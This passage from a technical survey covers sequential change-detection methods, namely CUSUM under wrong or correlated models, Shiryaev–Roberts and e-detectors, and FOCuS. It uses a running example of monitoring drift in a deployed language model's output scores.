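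The CUSUM above also detects only rises in the mean, and a fall makes an alarm less likely. To detect both, an operator can run two CUSUMs side by side, each with an ARL of 20,000. This raises the thresholds to about 7.24 and, for the rise to 0.35, increases the delay from 49 to 55.

### When the increment is wrong

In practice the operator rarely knows f₁, and often knows f₀ only roughly. The recursion still runs with any score Y in place of the log-likelihood ratio, provided that Y is negative on average before the change and sometimes positive. Its false alarms then depend on the number ω > 0 that solves

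E₀[exp(ωY)] = 1,

where E₀ is the average under the baseline and E₁ the average after the change. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, uses this equation to analyse detectors that watch a language model's output token by token. The ARL grows like exp(ωh). If Y is positive on average after the change, the delay is about h/E₁[Y], which for a given ARL means

delay ≈ log(ARL) / (ωE₁[Y]).

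The quantity ωE₁[Y] is therefore the rate at which the score delivers usable evidence. For the true log-likelihood ratio, ω is 1 and the rate is the KL divergence. (Itkin writes the ARL as exp(ωh) with a vanishing relative error. In fact a constant factor remains, such as the fourteen in the running example, but it alters the delay by only a bounded number of observations.)

No score can do better than the KL divergence, and the reason takes two lines. Multiply the baseline density by exp(ωY). By the definition of ω the result is again a probability density, f̃, and ωY is exactly the log-likelihood ratio between f̃ and f₀. Averaging over the real post-change data gives

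ωE₁[Y] = D(f₁‖f₀) − D(f₁‖f̃),

and the last term is never negative. Zhou and colleagues draw a useful conclusion from this. Every CUSUM-like rule is the optimal detector for some change, from f₀ to f̃, whether or not anybody chose that change. The rule loses efficiency according to how far f̃ is from what really happens.

The same equation applies when the assumed baseline is wrong. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 instead of 0.10, ω falls from 1 to 0.69, and the ARL at a threshold of 6.55 drops to about 1,700.

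For normal observations, if the real shift is less than half the assumed one, the statistic still tends to fall after the change, only more slowly than before. Suppose the assumed shift is 0.5 standard deviations, from 0.30 to 0.35, but the real one is 0.2 standard deviations, to 0.32. The average increment after the change is then 5 × (0.32 − 0.325) = −0.025 nats.

*Many Steps into One*, published in October 2026, shows how the delay then depends on the ARL. If the average increment after the change is positive, the statistic climbs steadily and the delay grows like log(ARL), as earlier work had shown, including *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM* (2024) by Cooper and Meyn. If the average is zero, the statistic wanders up to the threshold and the delay grows like the square of log(ARL). If the average is negative, an alarm requires a chance run of high scores, much as a false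 alarm does. The delay then grows exponentially with h, and so like the ARL raised to the power θ/ω, where θ > 0 solves E₁[exp(θY)] = 1. For a real mean of 0.32, θ is 0.2.

Siegmund's approximation gives the size of the effect in the running example. The first three columns of delays are for a chart that assumes 0.35:

| ARL | Real mean 0.35 | Real mean 0.325 | Real mean 0.32 | Real mean 0.32, chart assumes 0.32 |
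|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49 | 200 | 350 | 220 |
| 1,000,000 | 86 | 550 | 1,400 | 450 |
| 100,000,000 | 120 | 1,100 | 4,400 | 680 |

At the operator's ARL of 10,000, the wrong assumption delays detection by 130 observations, which is undesirable but tolerable. The delay becomes serious for operators who want very rare false alarms.

Zhou and colleagues consider a stored answer that fails 5% of the time while healthy and 25% of the time once some of its facts have changed. A counter that adds 1 for a failure, subtracts 1 for a success and never goes below zero is optimal for detecting a jump from 5% to 95%, but its average increment is still negative when the failure rate rises only to 25%. With an alarm at 4, its ARL is about 150,000 uses and its delay is 232. Raising the alarm to 5 increases the ARL to about 2.9 million and triples the delay to 716. A counter that adds 7 for a failure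 and subtracts 1 for a success, close to the true likelihood ratio, has delays of 41 and 54 uses at about the same two ARLs.

The penalty was smaller on real model errors. In 217 cases where a stored answer had become only partly wrong, equal weights needed 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses as the best weighting tested.

The analysis also corrects a theorem in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models* (Wu and Yang, 2016), which states that the expected delay is infinite when the average increment after the change is negative. The proof treats CUSUM as a collection of separate tests, one starting at each observation and never restarting. Each such test has some chance of never raising an alarm, so its expected delay is infinite. But CUSUM starts again after every reset, so it can still raise an alarm after earlier attempts fail. With the counter that raises an alarm at 4,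 a single test begun at the change has a 98.8% chance of never raising an alarm, yet CUSUM's expected delay is 232 uses.

An operator who doesn't know the size of the change can therefore aim low. If the change lies somewhere in a known range, Zhou and colleagues show for success-or-failure data that assuming the smallest change in the range gives the best worst-case delay, to a first approximation. The running example shows the same trade-off, here beside the calibrated histogram windows, all at an ARL of 10,000:

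| Mean after the change | CUSUM assuming 0.35 | CUSUM assuming 0.32 | Windows of 100 | Windows of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 49 | 64 | 140 | 660 |
| 0.325 | 200 | 160 | 700 | 820 |
| 0.3125 | 990 | 480 | 3,600 | 1,200 |

Assuming a mean of 0.32 delays detection by 15 observations if the mean moves to 0.35, but shortens it by about 500 if the mean moves only to 0.3125. Both CUSUMs are faster than both windows in every row, even when their assumption is wrong. The comparison somewhat favours the CUSUMs, since a histogram check would also detect a fall in the mean or a change in the spread. Methods such as FOCuS avoid having to assume a size of shift by searching all sizes at once, and others learn the increment from labelled examples.

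### Dependent observations

Neighbouring scores from a deployed model are often correlated. Positive correlation makes high scores come in runs, and a run of high scores is what CUSUM looks for. If each score has correlation φ with the one before, in the standard first-order autoregressive model, the exponent ω for a chart designed for independent normal data falls from 1 to

(1 − φ)/(1 + φ).

Even a correlation of 0.2 reduces it to two thirds. At a threshold of 6.55, the running example's ARL drops from 10,000 to below 2,000. Negative correlation makes false alarms rarer than planned.

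This is a familiar problem in quality control. Polunchenko and Raghavan cite case studies in which charts designed for independent data led to seriously misleading conclusions on correlated data. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) finds the same problem in a chart that monitors several measurements together. The chart was designed for an ARL of 370, but it gives false alarms much more often as the correlation grows.

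CUSUM can account for dependence by using the density of each observation given all earlier ones, so the increment becomes the logarithm of f₁(x | past)/f₀(x | past). The bound ARL ≥ eʰ then holds again under any form of dependence, as long as the conditional baseline density is right. Polunchenko and Raghavan show that in the autoregressive model, the ratio for a shift in level depends only on the residual, which is the score minus φ times the previous score. The residuals are independent, so CUSUM on them is the ordinary CUSUM and remains optimal. If the correlation itself changes, CUSUM is proved optimal only to first order, meaning that its delay divided by the best possible delay tends to 1 as the ARL grows.

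Correlation reduces the information in each score, and correct calibration doesn't recover it. With φ = 0.2, each score after the change in the running example supplies 0.083 nats instead of 0.125, because the previous score already supplied part of its information. At an ARL of 10,000, the delay rises from 49 observations to 69.

An operator can also keep the simple increment and recalibrate its threshold on simulated streams or resampled reference data that preserve the dependence. Resampling whole conversations keeps the correlation within each one, which shuffling individual scores would destroy. *EWMA and CUSUM control charts in the presence of correlation* computes ARLs for autocorrelated processes with measurement error by simulation, Markov chains and integral equations.

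Single-observation thresholds are more robust to correlation. If 1 in 10,000 baseline scores exceeds the threshold, Nguyen and Wang's inequality guarantees an ARL of at least 5,000, even if the scores are dependent. CUSUM with an increment designed for independent data has no comparable guarantee.

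## Shiryaev–Roberts and e-detectors: alarms without a known distribution

CUSUM's false-alarm guarantee depends on how accurately the operator knows the baseline distribution, and even slightly underestimating its spread can make false alarms several times as frequent. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a close relative of CUSUM, has a short proof that its ARL meets the target. An assumption about the mean score is enough for this proof, so the operator doesn't need to know the full baseline distribution.

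### Adding up the candidates

Let Λ(x) = f₁(x)/f₀(x) be the likelihood ratio of an observation, whose logarithm is CUSUM's increment ℓ(x). The evidence for a change at observation k is the product Λ(Xₖ) × … × Λ(Xₙ). CUSUM looks for the largest of these products. Shiryaev–Roberts, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed in the 1960s, adds them together. Each new observation multiplies every product by the same ratio and brings in one new candidate, so the sum follows the recursion

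Rₜ = (Rₜ₋₁ + 1) × Λ(Xₜ), with R₀ = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when Rₜ reaches a threshold b. It stores one number and, given the likelihood ratio, updates it with one addition and one multiplication, so each update takes constant time and memory even in the worst case.

To bound the ARL, start with the average of Λ(Xₜ) under the baseline, which is the integral of (f₁/f₀) × f₀. That is the integral of f₁, which is 1. Therefore

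E∞[Rₜ | past] = Rₜ₋₁ + 1.

The sum grows by exactly 1 per observation on average, so Rₜ − t is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Now stop at the alarm time T or at observation n, whichever comes first. At that moment the average of R equals the average time elapsed, which is at most E∞[T]. Letting n grow, and using the fact that R is never negative, gives E∞[R_T] ≤ E∞[T]. But R_T is at least b when the alarm comes, so

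b ≤ E∞[R_T] ≤ E∞[T] = ARL.

If the ARL is infinite, there is nothing to prove.

CUSUM takes the largest of the positive terms that Shiryaev–Roberts adds up. The largest term is never more than the sum, so with the same threshold b, CUSUM never raises an alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts does, and its ARL is also at least b. Setting b = eʰ gives the bound from the previous section.

The bound is much tighter for the sum. At b = 10,000 in the running example, CUSUM has an ARL of about 143,000 and Shiryaev–Roberts has one of about 13,400, which exceeds b only because the statistic jumps past the threshold. For an operator who has to rely on the bound, the sum reduces the delay from 70 observations to 55. It has no advantage if the operator can calibrate the threshold exactly, since the worst-case delays at an ARL of 10,000 are about 52 observations for Shiryaev–Roberts and 49 for CUSUM.

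### From likelihood ratios to bets

The proof used only the facts that Λ is never negative and that its average given the past is 1. It also works if the average is below 1, because R then grows more slowly. Any quantity with these properties can replace the likelihood ratio, and statisticians think of such a quantity as the return on a bet.

Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that, before a change, the mean of the next score is at most m whatever came before. A ticket that pays x/m dollars when the score is x is then worth at most one dollar on average. A gambler who spends a share λ of each dollar on such tickets and keeps the rest in cash ends the round with

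L(x) = 1 + λ(x/m − 1)

dollars for each dollar. In the running example m is 0.30. With λ = 0.9, ten cents stay in cash, ninety cents go on the ticket, and the factor becomes L(x) = 1 + 3(x − 0.30). A score of 0.45 turns a dollar into $1.45, and a score of 0.21 turns it into 73 cents. While the mean stays at or below 0.30, no gambler can profit from these tickets on average, so large winnings are evidence that the mean has risen.

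Three definitions make this precise. An e-value is a nonnegative random quantity whose average is at most 1 under every baseline that the operator allows. An e-process is a nonnegative running measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 at any stopping time, such as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps reinvesting it. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, adapted the idea to changes that may come at any time. An e-detector is a nonnegative process M with

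E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping time τ and every allowed baseline. An alarm when M reaches b has an ARL of at least b, by the last step of the proof above.

Shin and colleagues describe a gambler who receives one new dollar at each observation and invests it from then on. The sum form of the e-detector is the gambler's total wealth. The maximum form is the wealth grown from the single most successful dollar. They generalise Shiryaev–Roberts and CUSUM respectively:

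sum form: Rₜ = (Rₜ₋₁ + 1) × L(Xₜ)

maximum form: Mₜ = max(Mₜ₋₁, 1) × L(Xₜ)

Without a change, the total wealth after t observations averages at most t dollars, the amount paid in.

The guarantee holds for every baseline in which each score's mean, given the past, is at most 0.30. The distribution can have any shape and spread and can change from one score to the next, so the guarantee still holds if the spread was underestimated.

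The paper lists other baseline classes that allow e-detectors, including distributions symmetric about zero and pairs of streams that share one unknown distribution. For some classes, such as all log-concave densities, e-processes exist but useful betting factors do not, so the recursions no longer apply and updating the e-detector can take time proportional to the length of the stream.

### The running example as a bet

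The eight scores used for CUSUM give these values:

| Observation | Score | Factor | Sum form | Maximum form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 2.05 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 2.23 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 4.68 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 1.21 | 6.87 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 7.87 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 1.33 | 11.80 | 2.33 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.27 | 16.25 | 2.96 |

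At observation 4, the sum form is (2.23 + 1) × 1.45 = 4.68. The maximum form has fallen below 1 by then, so it starts again from one dollar, as CUSUM does after a reset. By observation 8, the gambler has paid in eight dollars and holds $16.25, a profit, but far below the threshold of 10,000.

How fast the wealth grows after a change depends on the average logarithm of the factor. When the mean is 0.35, that average is about 0.101 nats per observation. It is less than the logarithm of the average factor, log 1.15 = 0.14, because a percentage loss hurts a reinvesting gambler more than an equal percentage gain helps. (The normal curve puts about 0.1% of baseline scores below zero, where a real Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot fall. These calculations ignore them.)

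Dividing log 10,000 by 0.101 gives a delay of 91 observations. An upper bound from Shin and colleagues, which adds an allowance for the variability of the factor, puts the worst-case delay at no more than about 100. The maximum form comes close to these figures. The sum form is quicker, because it also counts the dollars invested just before and after the change. The table compares delays for a change that comes while the statistic is at zero:

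| Detector | Assumption about the baseline | Threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, calibrated | Independent, known normal distribution | 700 | 49 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | Independent, known normal distribution | 10,000 | 55 |
| CUSUM, guaranteed threshold | Independent, known normal distribution | 10,000 | 70 |
| Bet, sum form | Mean given the past at most 0.30 | 10,000 | 68 |
| Bet, maximum form | Mean given the past at most 0.30 | 10,000 | 90 |

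The thresholds are on the scale of the likelihood ratio or the gambler's wealth, so a threshold of 700 corresponds to CUSUM's 6.55 nats. Calibration requires a baseline that the operator can simulate, and a class this broad doesn't provide one. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the sum form with the guaranteed threshold b, since the maximum form is never faster at that threshold.

### What the weaker assumption costs

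Some of the extra delay is unavoidable. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, proved a limit for any detector that must keep its ARL at γ or more for a whole class of baselines. As γ grows, its worst-case delay by Pollak's measure is at least about

log γ / KL_inf,

where KL_inf is the smallest KL divergence from the post-change distribution to any baseline in the class. The detector has to avoid false alarms even on the allowed baseline that most resembles the changed stream. For scores with a bounded mean, Ram and Ramdas also constructed a detector that attains this limit.

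In the running example, the post-change distribution is 0.125 nats from the normal baseline, but only about 0.106 nats from the nearest distribution on [0, 1] with a mean of at most 0.30. By these formulas, the best delay therefore rises about 18%, from 74 to 87 observations. Betting with λ = 0.9 instead of the best value, which is close to 1, adds another four observations.

Uncertainty about m can increase the delay much more. If the true baseline mean is above m, say 0.31, the guarantee fails. An operator who estimates the mean from 100 reference scores, with a typical error of 0.01, might set m at 0.32 to be safe. The best growth rate then drops to about 0.043 nats, and the delay more than doubles. A broad baseline class also makes some changes undetectable. If the scores normally average 0.25, a rise to 0.30 counts as normal because it still satisfies the assumption.

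Correlated scores can violate the assumption even when nothing has changed. If the long-run mean is 0.30 and neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.2, the expected next score after a score of 0.50 is 0.34. The operator can instead replace m at each step with an upper limit on the mean of the next score given the earlier ones. This keeps the guarantee if the limit is right, but the operator must then model how the mean depends on earlier scores, though still not the scores' shape or spread.

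### Choosing the size of the bet

The best bet depends on the size of the change. The table gives the growth rate in nats per observation for three bets and three post-change means:

| Bet | Mean 0.35 | Mean 0.325 | Mean 0.3125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.3 | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| λ = 0.6 | 0.078 | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.101 | 0.027 | −0.013 |

The largest bet is best for the largest shift but loses money on the smallest shift, even though the mean has risen. CUSUM has the same weakness when its assumed shift is more than twice the real one.

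A gambler who doesn't know the size of the change can split each new dollar among several bets. The total wealth is then a weighted average of e-detectors, which is itself an e-detector because averaging preserves the bound E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]. With three equal shares, the total is at least one third of what the best bet alone would have earned. The gambler therefore needs at most log 3 (about 1.1) extra nats to reach the threshold, or about 11 observations when the mean rises to 0.35. Shin and colleagues warn that following whichever λ has done best in hindsight generally does not produce an e-detector. If the baseline mean is known exactly, the mixture can also include bets on a fall.

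With K bets, each update takes K times as long as with one. If the operator names the smallest and largest changes of interest, K is fixed in advance and the time per observation is constant in the worst case. Without a smallest change, the detector needs ever smaller bets to find smaller shifts. In the paper's version for this case, the number of bets grows with the logarithm of the number of observations, so the time per observation also grows, though slowly enough for most uses.

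Shin and colleagues tested a mixture of 190 bets on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from the 2010–11 season to 2017–18. The score for each game was the team's points minus its opponent's. They treated an average score of at most −1 as the baseline and looked for a rise to more than +1. The only other assumption was that no team wins by more than 80 points, which let them rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1. A threshold of 1,000 guaranteed an ARL of at least 1,000 games, or about 12 regular seasons.

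The sum form raised its alarm on 10 March 2015, late in the first season after LeBron James returned to the team. The maximum form, with the same threshold, did not raise one until 6 February 2016. The example shows that the method can work without a model of basketball scores, but one alarm on historical data is not enough to test the false-alarm rate.

A simulation in the same paper allows a fairer comparison. The observations were independent zeros and ones, the chance of a one rose from 0.5 to 0.6, and the target ARL was 500. A calibrated CUSUM that used the true post-change probability had a worst average delay of 91 observations. The delay was 124 for a calibrated detector that re-estimated the size of the change at every step, which took more computation as the stream grew. The sum-form mixture fell between them without any calibration, and it was faster than CUSUM when the change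 occurred near observation 500. However, binary data suit the method well, because the mean determines the whole distribution and so a bet on the mean is a likelihood ratio.

### Limits on early false alarms

An e-detector restricts when false alarms happen as well as how often. Ramdas proved this in August 2026 by applying the definition to a well-chosen stopping time. Let T be the time when M reaches b, let σ be any other stopping time, and stop at whichever comes first. If T comes first, M is at least b at that moment, so

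b × P(T ≤ σ) ≤ E[M at the earlier of T and σ] ≤ E[σ].

Dividing by b gives the optional-horizon inequality, P(T ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/b. For any fixed t, the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/b. An operator with b = 10,000 and 1,000 scores a day therefore has at most a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first day. The coin-toss rule from the first section has the same ARL but a 50% chance of a false alarm on the first observation, so ARL control alone does not imply the inequality.

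The horizon σ can depend on the data, so the inequality still limits the chance of a false alarm within a monitoring period even if a team decides when to end it by looking at the scores so far. A limit of t/b for every fixed t does not guarantee this. Ramdas gives a rule that satisfies all the fixed limits with b = 10 but has a 50% chance of a false alarm within a data-dependent period that averages three observations. The inequality would limit that chance to 30%.

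Conversely, any alarm rule that satisfies the inequality for every σ is the threshold rule of some e-detector, namely the process that equals 0 before the alarm and b from then on. This process does not help in designing a detector, but it shows that considering only e-detectors excludes no rule that satisfies the inequality.

Rules that control only the ARL correspond to a larger class, which Ramdas calls weak e-detectors. Their defining inequality has to hold only when the process first reaches some level. The fast-starting chart from the first section belongs to this class. Its ARL is 100, but it satisfies the optional-horizon inequality only for b up to 10, because it has a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation.

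Weak e-detectors cannot safely be averaged, which rules out mixtures of bets. For example, suppose two coin-toss rules each have an ARL of 4, but one raises an alarm on the first toss if it is heads and the other if it is tails. Each rule can be represented by a process that jumps from 0 to 4 at its alarm. Exactly one process has jumped after the first toss, so their average is always 2. If the average were a weak e-detector, an alarm when it reaches 2 would have an ARL of at least 2, but this alarm always comes at observation 1.

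### When nobody can say what the baseline is

The operator still has to choose a limit, such as 0.30, in advance. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes this requirement with a detector that tests whether any single distribution could explain the whole stream.

For scores whose mean may be anything, it runs a sum-form e-detector for every candidate mean θ, testing the claim that the mean has been θ all along. The statistic is the smallest of these sums, so an alarm comes only when there is enough evidence against every constant mean. If nothing has changed, the true mean is among the candidates, and the smallest sum cannot exceed the sum for that mean. The statistic is therefore an e-detector, with an ARL of at least b and the t/b limit on early false alarms. It detects falls as readily as rises.

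When the operator supplies no baseline, the detector has to learn it from the stream. If the change comes at observation 3, almost all the data come from the new distribution, and the stream looks like one that never changed. Saha and Ramdas prove that the delay approaches the usual log b divided by the information per observation when the period before the change is long compared with log b. For scores with normal-like tails and a known spread of 0.10, this again gives a delay of 74 observations for a rise of 0.05.

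The computation per observation is harder to control. The evidence against θ depends on the average of the scores since each possible starting point, so a direct calculation has to revisit every starting point at every step. If later starting points get smaller weights, the same construction limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it takes longer to detect later changes.

### Which changes are detectable at all

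Some changes are undetectable by any detector with these guarantees. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, identified exactly which ones, for independent observations with one distribution before the change and another after it. The detector must have an ARL of at least γ, a false-alarm probability of at most t/γ in the first t observations, and a delay that becomes negligible compared with γ as γ grows.

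Such a detector exists if and only if some list of bounded test scores, each computed from a fixed number of consecutive observations, meets two conditions. Every score must average at most zero under every allowed baseline, and every change of interest must make at least one score positive on average. The list may be countably infinite. For rises in a bounded mean, the single score x − m is enough. If the baseline is one known distribution, a suitable list exists for every possible change, under a mild technical condition that ordinary numerical data satisfy.

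When the list exists, a mixture of bets on its members detects each change with a delay proportional to log γ. The list is also necessary, because any detector with a delay below γ/2 can be turned into a test score of the required kind. The detector runs for γ − 1 observations and receives the value (γ − T)/γ if it raises an alarm at time T, or zero if it raises none. The limit on early false alarms keeps the average value below ½ when nothing has changed, and the short delay puts the average above ½ after a change. Subtracting ½ from the value gives the test score. Without a list, every detector therefore has a delay of at least γ/2, half the ARL target, for some change.

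If every rise of interest is at least Δ, a single detector can detect them all with a delay of at most a constant times (1 + log γ)/Δ². Without a minimum, each fixed rise is still detectable, but no single bound on the delay holds for all rises, because a small enough rise is almost indistinguishable from the baseline.

The result fails if the operator requires only a large ARL. In Ramdas's counterexample, each observation contains an infinite row of coin flips. Each position in the row has its own possible baseline, under which the flip at that position is always heads and the others are fair. After the change, every flip is fair. No list of test scores can detect this change, but a rule with an ARL between γ and γ + 2 detects it within two observations on average.

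The rule picks one position at random at the start and raises an alarm at the first tails there. If it picks the position where tails never come, it raises an alarm only after a very long wait. Otherwise, a false alarm follows within about two observations. For most of the baselines, nearly every run ends with an early false alarm, and the rare long waits make up almost the entire ARL.

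## FOCuS: searching every size of change at low cost

CUSUM needs an assumed size of change, and a mixture of bets needs a list of possible sizes. The generalised likelihood-ratio (GLR) test needs neither. After each observation, it finds the starting point and size of change that best fit the data, and it raises an alarm if they fit much better than no change.

In the running example, let z = (x − 0.30)/0.10 be a score's distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations. Suppose that the change came at observation k, that m observations have arrived since then, and that their z values add up to S. The log-likelihood ratio for a shift of μ standard deviations is

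μS − mμ²/2.

This reaches its maximum, S²/(2m), when μ = S/m, the average z since the change. The GLR statistic is the largest S²/(2m) over all k. A detector that looks only for rises ignores any k for which S is negative.

CUSUM needs only one number because it assumes a single size of shift, and a candidate change-point that scores lower than another at that size will always score lower. When the search covers every size, a candidate may score lower than another at one size and higher at a different size. A direct calculation therefore checks all n candidates at observation n, which adds up to about 500 billion checks over a stream of a million observations.

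### Windows and grids

Two older methods keep computation per observation constant by searching less. A moving-sum detector, or MOSUM, sums a fixed number w of recent observations and raises an alarm when the sum divided by √w is too large. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) shows that a window of 50 quickly finds a shift of one standard deviation but misses a shift of 0.2. The larger shift raises the statistic to 7.1 on average, and the smaller one raises it only to 1.4. A longer window would find the small shift but delay detection of the large one, as with the histogram checks. An operator can run several windows at once, but each must store every observation it covers.

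The other method is to run a grid of CUSUMs, each assuming a different shift. If each assumed shift is double the one before and the true shift is within the grid's range, the best-placed CUSUM accumulates at least eight ninths of the available evidence per observation. If the true shift is outside that range, the grid has the same weakness as a single CUSUM with the wrong assumed shift.

### How FOCuS discards candidates

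Romano and colleagues found a way to calculate the GLR statistic exactly without checking every candidate. Their algorithm, Functional Online CuSUM (FOCuS), runs Page's recursion for every shift at once:

Qₙ(μ) = max(0, Qₙ₋₁(μ) + μ(zₙ − μ/2)).

For a fixed μ, this is an ordinary CUSUM. As a function of μ, it is the maximum of the zero line, which represents no change, and several quadratic curves, one for each candidate change-point. A new observation adds the same quantity to every curve, so the difference between two curves is fixed by the observations between their change-points. FOCuS can therefore permanently delete a candidate whose curve is not the highest at any μ.

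*A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Ward, Romano and colleagues, 2023) reduces the deletion rule to a comparison of averages. When the test is looking for rises, the surviving candidates divide the stream into blocks, and each block must have a higher average than the one before. A new score starts as its own block. If its average is no higher than that of the previous block, the two merge and the later candidate is deleted. The merged block may then merge with the one before it. The baseline acts as an initial block with an average of 0.30.

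The last five of the eight scores used for CUSUM illustrate the rule. We can leave out the first three because the average from each one through observation 3 is below 0.30, so none of them survives as a candidate.

| Observation | Score | Block averages | Surviving change-points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.373 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.41 | 0.373, 0.41 | 4 and 7 |
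| 8 | 0.39 | 0.373, 0.40 | 4 and 7 |

Observation 5 shows why deletion is safe. A change at observation 4 fits the data better than a change at 5 for every shift below 3 standard deviations, because the score at observation 4 was high. A change at 6 fits better than a change at 5 for every shift above 1.4. These two ranges cover every possible shift, so a change at 5 can never be the best fit, whatever scores come later.

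At observation 8, the two surviving curves are 4.2μ − 2.5μ² for a change at observation 4 and 2μ − μ² for a change at observation 7. Their peaks are 1.76 and 1.00, so the GLR statistic is 1.76 nats, and the estimated new mean is 0.84. At μ = 0.5, the first curve equals 1.475, which matches the CUSUM that assumed a mean of 0.5.

### Average cost and worst-case cost

Each observation adds one candidate. FOCuS then compares the last two blocks repeatedly until they no longer need to merge. Each comparison either removes a candidate or ends the step. Since a candidate can be removed only once, the first T observations require fewer than 2T comparisons, so deletion takes constant time per observation on average.

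Finding the highest peak takes longer, because FOCuS has to check every surviving curve. Romano and colleagues prove that, for independent observations from one continuous distribution, the expected number of surviving curves for rises is at most log T + 1 after T observations, which is less than 15 at the millionth observation. If the stream contains an undetected change, the limit is 2(log(T/2) + 1). When the baseline is known, FOCuS needs only about half as many curves. A detector that also looks for falls keeps a second list, but it checks only one list per observation, since a high score cannot strengthen the evidence for a fall. On an ordinary computer, FOCuS processed a million observations in less than a second.

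Ward and colleagues avoid most of the remaining checks. A candidate's curve is the sum of the curves of its own block and all later ones, and the peak of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the peaks. In the example, the block peaks are 0.81 and 1.00, so the statistic cannot exceed 1.81. If the alarm threshold is higher, it is enough to check the newest curve and add a stored total. In their simulations, this reduced the average number of curves checked per observation from about 7.4 to 1, and each step took about 15 arithmetic operations. The number of checks rose briefly between a change and its detection.

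The constant average time has been observed in experiments but not proven, and none of these averages limits the time a single step can take. If every score is higher than the last, no blocks merge and the list grows with the stream. One low score can then remove the whole list in a single step. A system with a strict time limit can use a capped version, which uses a grid of P shifts to choose at most P curves to keep. Its statistic is never lower than that of a CUSUM grid with the same P shifts. In simulations with 10 grid points, the capped version performed almost identically to the exact version.

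| Method | Average time per observation | Worst-case time | Average memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct GLR | Grows with n | Grows with n | Grows with n |
| Grid of K CUSUMs | K updates | K updates | K numbers |
| FOCuS | Grows with log n | Grows with n | Grows with log n |
| FOCuS with stored peaks | Constant in experiments | Grows with n | Grows with log n |
| FOCuS capped at P curves | At most proportional to P | Proportional to P | At most P curves |

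### What the wider search costs in delay

Searching every shift gives chance fluctuations more ways to look like a change, so the threshold has to be higher. For an ARL of 10,000 in the running example, it is about 8.7 nats, compared with 6.55 for the CUSUM that assumes 0.35. The table uses approximations for high thresholds and assumes a known baseline:

| Mean after the change | CUSUM assuming 0.35 | CUSUM assuming 0.32 | FOCuS |
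|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3125 | 990 | 480 | 950 |
| 0.325 | 200 | 160 | 240 |
| 0.35 | 49 | 64 | 63 |
| 0.40 | 18 | 29 | 17 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 14 | 5 |

FOCuS does best on large shifts. If small ones matter most, a CUSUM with a low assumed shift is faster and simpler.

Romano and colleagues compared FOCuS with CUSUM grids in simulations with an ARL of one million. A 10-point grid detected changes slightly faster than FOCuS when the real shift matched a grid point, but could be much slower when the shift fell between points. With 20 points the differences were small, except for shifts outside the grid's range, where FOCuS had its largest advantage. A set of 20 moving windows performed worst. An operator who can name the smallest and largest shifts of interest therefore loses little by using a fine grid, and gets constant worst-case computation per observation.

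### When the baseline mean is unknown

The version of FOCuS described so far needs a known baseline mean and, like CUSUM, raises false alarms much more often if the operator sets that mean slightly too low. A second version avoids this by estimating the pre-change mean from the observations before each candidate change-point. It merges blocks by the same rule but starts without a baseline block.

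The evidence for a change then depends on how much data came before it. Together, n₀ observations before the change and m after it provide as much information as n₀m/(n₀ + m) observations with a known baseline. If the rise to 0.35 comes after 1,000 normal scores, the delay grows only from about 63 observations to 67. After 100 normal scores, the delay is about 170. After 50, the average evidence never exceeds 6.25 nats however long the operator waits, so the detector may never raise an alarm.

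Romano and colleagues tested both versions on streams whose mean changed at observation 100,000. Estimating the pre-change mean from the stream worked much better than fixing it from a small training sample. When the training sample was as large as the stream before the change, fixing the mean worked better for very small shifts, and estimating it from the stream worked slightly better for larger ones.

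### Thresholds and guarantees

FOCuS computes the GLR statistic but does not by itself guarantee a bound on false alarms. Because the GLR statistic uses the change size that best fits the data already seen, it is not generally an e-detector, so the short proof for Shiryaev–Roberts does not apply.

Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2020), in *A Note on Online Change Point Detection*, proved guarantees for the test with an unknown baseline mean. They assume that the observations are independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a known spread σ. The distribution can otherwise have any shape. At observation t, their detector compares the average of the first s observations with the average of the rest, for every s:

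√(s(t − s)/t) × |average before − average after|.

For normal scores with σ = 1, half the square of this quantity is the log-likelihood ratio in nats. The detector raises an alarm when the quantity exceeds 2√2 σ √log(t/α) for some s, which keeps the PFA below α. The threshold must rise with t because the longer a stream runs without a change, the more chances there are for a false alarm. A constant threshold of √6 σ √log(2^(1/3)(γ + 1)) instead guarantees an ARL of at least γ.

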